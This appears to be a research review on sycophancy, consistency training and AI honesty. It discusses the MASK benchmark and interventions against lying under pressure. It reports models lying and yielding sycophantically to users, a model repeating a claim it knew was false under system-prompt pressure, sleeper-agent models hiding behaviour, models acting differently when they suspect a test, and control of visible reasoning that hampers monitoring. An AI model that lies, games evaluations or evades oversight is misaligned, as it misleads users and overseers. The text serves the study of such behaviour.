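Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change after an objection with no new information, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". The objection followed every answer, so if *a* is the model's initial accuracy, the change in accuracy is

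$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

Here *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection contained no evidence, but it prompted the model to check its work.

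By Lee's formula, a model with the second pair of rates benefits only if its initial accuracy is below 76%. At 80%, it would lose about two points. But the rates also depend on the questions. Qwen3-4B started at 86% on an easier science test and still gained 3.9 points, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers.

Lee also tried to suppress yielding by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. At one strength, this cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of errors it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same, as in the first row of the table.

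### Training a model to ignore suggestions

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer a loaded prompt as they would answer the plain one. The loaded prompt adds a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong. In their simpler method, the original model answers the plain question *x*, and training makes that answer *y*₀ more likely for the loaded version *x̃*:

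$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_0\mid\tilde x)\big]$$

The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on MMLU questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
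| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

Sycophancy fell in every model with little effect on general accuracy. But the sycophancy test only included wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have done very well. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. The loss also treats the model's answer to the prompt without the suggestion as correct, even when it isn't. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that such methods made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

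Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the missing test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with four consistency methods, including the two Irpan and colleagues had used. They then took questions that the models got wrong unaided and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models adopted each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they adopted both far less often, and the drop was about as large for right suggestions as for wrong ones.

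The training worked mainly when the suggestion came before the answer options, as it had in the training data. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. The models had apparently learned to discount suggestions in a particular place rather than to judge whether they were right.

Only about a fifth of the suggestions in the training data were right, which is no better than guessing on a typical multiple-choice question, so it was reasonable for the model to learn to ignore them. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened the training without making it more selective.

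Rewarding correct answers may work better than training for stability. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning with cues, such as claims about what most people think, that supported right and wrong answers equally often. The reward penalised following wrong cues but gave no bonus for agreeing with right ones. Qwen3-4B became more accurate and more robust to misleading cues, and it still performed well when the cue was right.

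### Training a model to accept good objections too

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored points for giving the right answer and for leading to right answers later in the debate. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal amounts of data on resisting wrong arguments and on accepting right ones. They trained other models on only one of these two kinds of data. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B on a balanced test.

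| Training | Right when starting from a right answer | Right when starting from a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It also didn't make the model better at defending right answers, probably because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The tradeoff was clearer in the smaller Mistral-7B, whose score rose from 25% to 65% when it started from a right answer but fell from 66% to 22% when it started from a wrong one.

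When the 70B models were asked "Are you sure?", accuracy fell from 73% to 40% without training and stayed at about 73% with balanced training. It also barely moved with resistance training, but only because it was already down at 44% before the question. A test that reported only the drop in accuracy would make the resistance-trained model look almost perfect.

In an 8B model with balanced training, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. The model therefore seems to choose whichever answer it finds more plausible, which may not help when that answer is a common misconception.

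In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used similar training to teach models to keep right answers when a user pushed back without evidence. They also measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with relevant evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often. With 20 good and 20 bad objections, as in the first row of the earlier example, changes of that size would result in about four fewer correct answers.

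The tradeoff doesn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both behaviours in that model. Training on both behaviours together also helped on most datasets, but Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well, improved on both measures on only one of the four datasets.

More recent models show a similar link between resisting users and resisting other sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore gave such sources much less weight than Sonnet 5 did, but the rates don't show which model was more accurate. Half the suggestions corrected an error and half contradicted a right answer, so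 always adopting them and never adopting them would both give 50% accuracy. Instructions not to defer to the user also made the models less likely to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) proposes training on claims labelled with their source's reliability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's own answer is right with probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* disagrees. If their errors are independent, the source is more likely to be right when

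$$r(1-p)>p(1-r)\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r>p$$

A model that is 70% sure should defer to a source that is right 90% of the time but not to one that is right 60% of the time. After preference training on such examples, models deferred only to more reliable sources when they were more confident, and they followed a source's stated reliability over its prestige. But this depends on someone supplying the reliability figure, and the paper leaves open whether the approach extends to ordinary text without one.

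### When a document contradicts the model's memory

The documents a language model receives with a question can be wrong as well as irrelevant. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the supplied text contained a highly plausible false claim.

Telling the model always to trust its memory would only exchange one kind of error for another, as Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show. They gave models the same questions with right, missing or wrong facts, and scored the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a share π of the supplied facts is right, any fixed rule for choosing between text and memory has an expected score of

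$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

With the larger of the two models tested, methods that followed the supplied text scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method that relied on the model's memory scored close to zero in both cases, because that memory was wrong about as often as it was right. A method that scores 70 when the text is right and −60 when it is wrong therefore beats memory only if the text is right more than about 46% of the time.

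The amount of disagreement between a text and a model's memory doesn't show which is right. A method called AdaCAD gives a text more weight the more that text changes the model's predictions. When the text was wrong, AdaCAD gave it almost the same average weight whether the model's memory was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without a text, wrong text led to wrong answers 20% of the time without AdaCAD and 70% of the time with it.

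Pham Van and Tran's system has the model write notes from its stored knowledge, estimates how reliable each note is, and lets the user set π. It scored 45.3 overall with the larger model and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. The user needs a reasonable estimate of π, and the system did not help where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Checking another source can settle the conflict. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), models received a misleading summary but could search the archive behind it. All 34 correct answers across three versions of the model came from runs that searched the archive.

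### Which changes carry evidence?

For stability to make answers truer, developers need to specify how the right answer depends on each kind of change.

| Change | What it tells the model | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible noise or a rewording with the same meaning | Nothing new | The same answer, if it was right |
| "Are you sure?" | Nothing new, but a reason to check | The same answer, unless checking finds an error |
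| A user's claim or a supplied document | Depends on the source's reliability and any evidence it gives | Whichever answer is more likely to be true |
| A new stroke in a digit or an added "not" | The question itself may have changed | The right answer to the new question |

A loss that only rewards giving the same answer is suitable for the first row at most. Training on the other rows requires correct answers or information about reliability. Tramèr and colleagues' proof suggests that no simple measure of a change's size will sort changes into these groups, so developers will probably need labelled examples of each. Tests also need labelled examples, ideally in pairs, such as a right and a wrong suggestion for the same question, because a model that ignores every change will fail one of each pair.

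## Can a model be robust and still dishonest?

A model can resist attacks well and still say things it believes are false. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow a system prompt that steered it towards a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, even though it recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false.

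### Four models that separate the properties

Four imaginary models show that none of the properties guarantees another. "Robust" here means giving the same answer to every wording of a question.

| Model | Robust | Calibrated | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes common myths and repeats them under every wording, with 99% confidence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gives calibrated probabilities when asked for them, but as a sales assistant tells every customer the same lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
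| Changes its belief with the wording, reports each belief with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believes common myths but denies them because its operator says to, answers only some wordings, and gives 60% confidence to denials that are always true | No | No | Yes | No |

For any two of the properties, at least one of these models has the first without the second. The sales assistant is the most worrying of the four, because it would look reliable in tests of both consistency and calibration. The model in the last row tells the truth only because its operator's instruction happens to be right.

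### When does a model have a belief?

Testing honesty requires some way to find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, calls a model that makes a false statement dishonest if it assesses the statement as false, and incompetent if it assesses the statement as true. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity, can sometimes reveal which assessment the model made. Where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true, the document describes honesty as "operationally undefined".

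Ren and colleagues instead infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should answer correctly when asked, and should also use the fact elsewhere, such as when giving directions to the capital from the south of France. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether language models believe anything. As evidence for such beliefs, they cite work showing that a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, and that a model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is uses that fact consistently across prompts.

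One objection is that some models have no stable belief to report. The medical model MedGemma, for instance, was almost certain of "yes" for one wording of a question about a chest X-ray but leaned towards "no" for another, though neither wording gave it a reason to deceive. Ren and colleagues would say that such a model has no belief on the question and so can't lie about it. By that rule, the third model in the table is neither honest nor dishonest.

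A less disputable example of a model that is honest but not robust is one that reads a convincing but false report, changes its mind, and answers with what it now believes.

Stable answers don't prove a model has a belief. For yes-or-no questions, Ren and colleagues compare five answers, three to a direct question and two to related ones. If a model answered each at random, with an 80% chance of "yes", all five would agree about a third of the time. The model would then count as having a belief, and its next answer would contradict that belief about one time in five, even without pressure. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so this problem is probably worst for small ones.

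### How MASK applies pressure and scores lies

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. People wrote the pressure prompts, which fall into six types:

| Type | Source of the pressure |
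|---|---|
| Known facts | A situation makes it convenient to misreport a well-documented fact |
| Provided facts | The system prompt supplies private facts and encourages a false account of them |
| Doubling down | The model has already stated a falsehood and must confirm or correct it |
| Fabricated statistics | The task calls for invented or altered numbers |
| Continuations | A draft contains falsehoods and the user asks for more of it |
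| Disinformation | The user asks for false material directly |

The prompts avoid the word "lie" and obvious role-play. They also avoid claims of new evidence, because a model that believed the evidence would be changing its mind rather than lying. Some prompts lead the model to mislead its user, while others ask for text that could mislead somebody else.

The word "lie" is more debatable for that second group. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one doesn't believe, intending that someone accept it as true. But they build the intention into the scenarios and don't check for it in each reply. A user who asks for an article about a faked moon landing knows what they are getting, so the model's role is closer to ghostwriting than to lying, even if the article deceives later readers.

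To score a reply, another language model works out which answer to the proposition it implies, and a program compares that answer with the model's belief. Vague replies count as evasions. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the final result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much. The main score is

$$\text{honesty score}=1-P(\text{lie})=P(\text{honest})+P(\text{evasive or no belief})$$

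A pressure prompt might change what the model believes, in which case MASK would wrongly count its reply as a lie. To check for this, Ren and colleagues sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Excluding evasions, GPT-4o's follow-up answers agreed with the MASK labels 83.6% of the time, so most of the recorded lies don't seem to be changes in belief.

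### How often do models lie under pressure?

The first three columns of results below come from single tries. The share of clear statements that were lies leaves out evasions and missing beliefs. The last column counts prompts on which the model lied at least once in ten tries.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of clear statements | Lied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
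| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B lied least often of all the models tested, so it has the best honesty score, 86.9%. But it made very few clear statements that matched a stable belief, and when it took a clear position, it lied about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower honesty score, 73.4%, but it was explicitly honest more than three times as often.

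In an online discussion of the benchmark, a reader suggested a score that ignores evasions and missing beliefs, similar to the share of clear statements above. Ren and colleagues replied that they had considered dropping examples without a belief, but weren't sure it was fair to compare models on different sets of examples. Both scores are useful, because a model can get a high honesty score by answering candidly, evading the question or lacking a belief.

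The results for ten tries show how stable the lies are. Dividing the first column by the last gives a rough estimate of how often a model lies on the prompts that ever make it lie. The estimate is about 88% for Grok 2, 71% for GPT-4o, 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% for Llama 3.2 1B. A user who repeated a prompt to check one of Grok 2's lies would therefore usually have got the same lie again.

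The negative correlation between training compute and honesty (−0.60) arises partly because small models often have no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out those examples, the correlation weakened but stayed negative, and with the stricter ten-try score it disappeared. These results are therefore fairly weak evidence that scale makes models less honest, but they don't suggest that scale alone makes them more honest.

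Ren and colleagues also had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52 when all the examples were included.

Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, similar to the other models in that comparison. Scores fell when evaluators judged only the final response and not the reasoning before it. Honesty under pressure varies widely even among fairly recent models, and the fall for Mythos 5.1 shows that it can get worse from one release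 to the next.

A high MASK score also doesn't mean a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 vision-language models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. It found no statistically significant relationship, and GPT-5 scored high on MASK but was about average as an impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Deceiving other players is also part of the game, so a model could do it well and still refuse to mislead a user.

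### Does honesty include being right?

Some developers have used "honesty" to cover factual accuracy. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 model card in which Anthropic said its honesty evaluations test whether models provide "accurate and factual information". Evans and colleagues use definitions that distinguish honesty from factual accuracy.

The definition of honesty can change which of two models counts as more honest. In the MASK results, Grok 2 had accurate beliefs on 72.5% of examples and lied on 63.0%, while the figures for Llama 2 7B were 33.6% and 21.5%. Grok 2 is far more honest if honesty means being right about the facts, but Llama 2 7B is more honest if it means not contradicting one's beliefs. However, many of Llama 2 7B's non-lies were evasions or cases where it had no belief.

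The definition also changes how to read a trend in TruthfulQA scores. Ren and colleagues recount that scores first fell as language models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and then rose again in still larger ones. Models therefore became less honest and then more honest by the broader definition, but the scores can't show a change in honesty by the narrower one, because they don't measure whether a model believed its wrong answers.

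Anthropic now reports the measures separately, which helps because a single honesty score would hide that Mythos 5.1 got worse mainly at resisting system prompts. It did worse on MASK than its recent predecessors. On factual questions without web access, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score there was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. In an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, it was somewhat more honest than earlier models, with fewer false claims to have finished a task and less sycophancy.

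If adversarial training raised a model's TruthfulQA score, a developer using the broader definition of honesty could report that the training had made the model more honest. But the score might have risen because the model learned new facts or refused more questions.

### Honesty under pressure as a form of robustness

Pressure to lie resembles an input perturbation, which is the strongest connection between robustness and honesty. The pressure changes the prompt but gives the model no new evidence about the facts, so its answer should stay the same. MASK in effect compares a model's outputs with and without the pressure, which is also how researchers measure robustness, but a model can pass MASK by evading the question as well as by repeating its answer.

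This also exposes a gap in the test. If a model told the same lie in response to neutral questions, MASK would record the lie as its belief, and the model would lose points for accuracy but not for honesty. Detecting such a consistent lie would require other evidence, such as internal activity or actions that make sense only if the model believes something else. For example, a model might say that a bridge is open while always planning routes that avoid it.

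If pressure is a kind of perturbation, training against it should help. A developer could collect a model's neutral answers and train it to give the same answers under pressure, much like the consistency training used against sycophancy. The target needs to be the original model's neutral answer, because a model rewarded only for matching its neutral and pressured answers could tell the same lie in both cases.

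This kind of training could make a model's statements truer, but only up to the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose a model has the right belief on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and lies on a random 30 of the 100. On average, 24 of those lies are false, and the other 6 are true because the model's belief was wrong. The model therefore makes 62 true statements on average. If training stops all the lying and changes nothing else, it makes 80 true statements and believes the other 20, which are false.

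### Can developers make models resist pressure to lie?

Ren and colleagues tried two interventions on small, older models. One added a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers. The other, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains a few added weights so that the model's activations move in the direction that distinguishes honest prompts from dishonest ones. For an input *x*, the target activations are

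$$h^{*}(x)=h(x)+\alpha\,\big[h(x^{+})-h(x^{-})\big]$$

Here *h* is the original activations, *x*⁺ is the input with an instruction to be honest, *x*⁻ is the same input with an instruction to be dishonest, and α sets the strength. Training minimises the squared distance between the model's activations and this target.

| Model | Gain from honesty prompt | Gain from LoRRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.2% | 6.6% |
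| Llama 2 13B | 8.8% | 13.1% |

Neither method stopped the models from lying, and a single sentence in the system prompt worked better than LoRRA on the smaller model. LoRRA isn't adversarial training, because it doesn't search for the prompt that puts the model under the most pressure.

Changing a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it, has produced larger gains. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three versions of this approach raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known and provided facts, and smaller for scenarios unlike those used to develop the method, such as invented statistics. The starting score is close to the 55.1% that Ren and colleagues' main formula gives for the same model, and far above the 24.7% of replies they counted as explicitly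 honest. If the steering paper used the same formula, some of the gain may have come from evasive replies.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes a method that selects a small set of weights using example prompts and then edits them. The test included 100 questions and three wordings of an instruction to lie, none of which were used to select the weights. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B made a clear false claim.

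| Method | Clear false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Edit of the same size to random weights | 66.5% |
| Prompt asking for honesty | 55.7% |
| Best of 15 activation-steering settings | 32.4% |
| Edit to selected weights | 8.3% |

Correct answers under pressure rose from 32% to 92%, so the edited model was mostly telling the truth, not just evading. The improvement carried over to new questions and wordings, but every test prompt still included an instruction to lie, unlike MASK's prompts.

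In a further experiment with five models, editing weights selected using explicit orders to lie reduced lying by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The reduction was 22.2 points when the weights were selected using falsehoods in fiction, and 18.3 when they were selected using falsehoods presented as mistakes. Editing weights selected using truthful paraphrases had almost no effect on average. The edit may therefore make a model less able to write anything false, whatever the purpose. That would reduce lying, but it could also interfere with writing a novel or a quiz with wrong options.

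### Does the improvement carry over to new situations?

Training on cases that resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test. Documents about the principles Claude should follow, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

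These experiments cover misbehaviour in general, not lying in particular. Still, they suggest that training a model on many pressure prompts paired with honest answers might mainly teach it to handle similar prompts. Teaching it why honesty matters might generalise to more situations. Neither approach strengthens the attack during training, so the results don't settle whether adversarial search would help.

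MASK scores also call for caution because Anthropic uses the public examples, which anyone can train on, deliberately or by accident. Scale Labs, whose parent company helped create the benchmark, runs a leaderboard on private examples. A model that scored much higher on the public examples than on the private ones would probably have learned something specific to the public examples.

Training against lies can also backfire. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can teach a model to hide an unwanted behaviour instead of losing it. A model might similarly learn to be honest only when a prompt looks like a test. Ren and colleagues tried to make their prompts realistic partly for this reason, avoiding placeholder names such as "ABC Company" that could reveal the test.

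More recent evidence suggests that this is a practical concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 post by cheema, discusses an audit in which investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

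For honesty, the size of that effect matters more than the awareness itself. Suppose a model is honest 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 75% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test on half of the prompts, its measured honesty is 85%, ten points higher than the 75% users would see if they never made it suspicious. If it behaves the same either way, recognising the test does no harm. The post calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and it is also a form of robustness, where the perturbations are signs of testing.

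Reading a model's reasoning can help tell the cases apart, as it did when Mythos 5.1 recognised a claim as false and repeated it anyway. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
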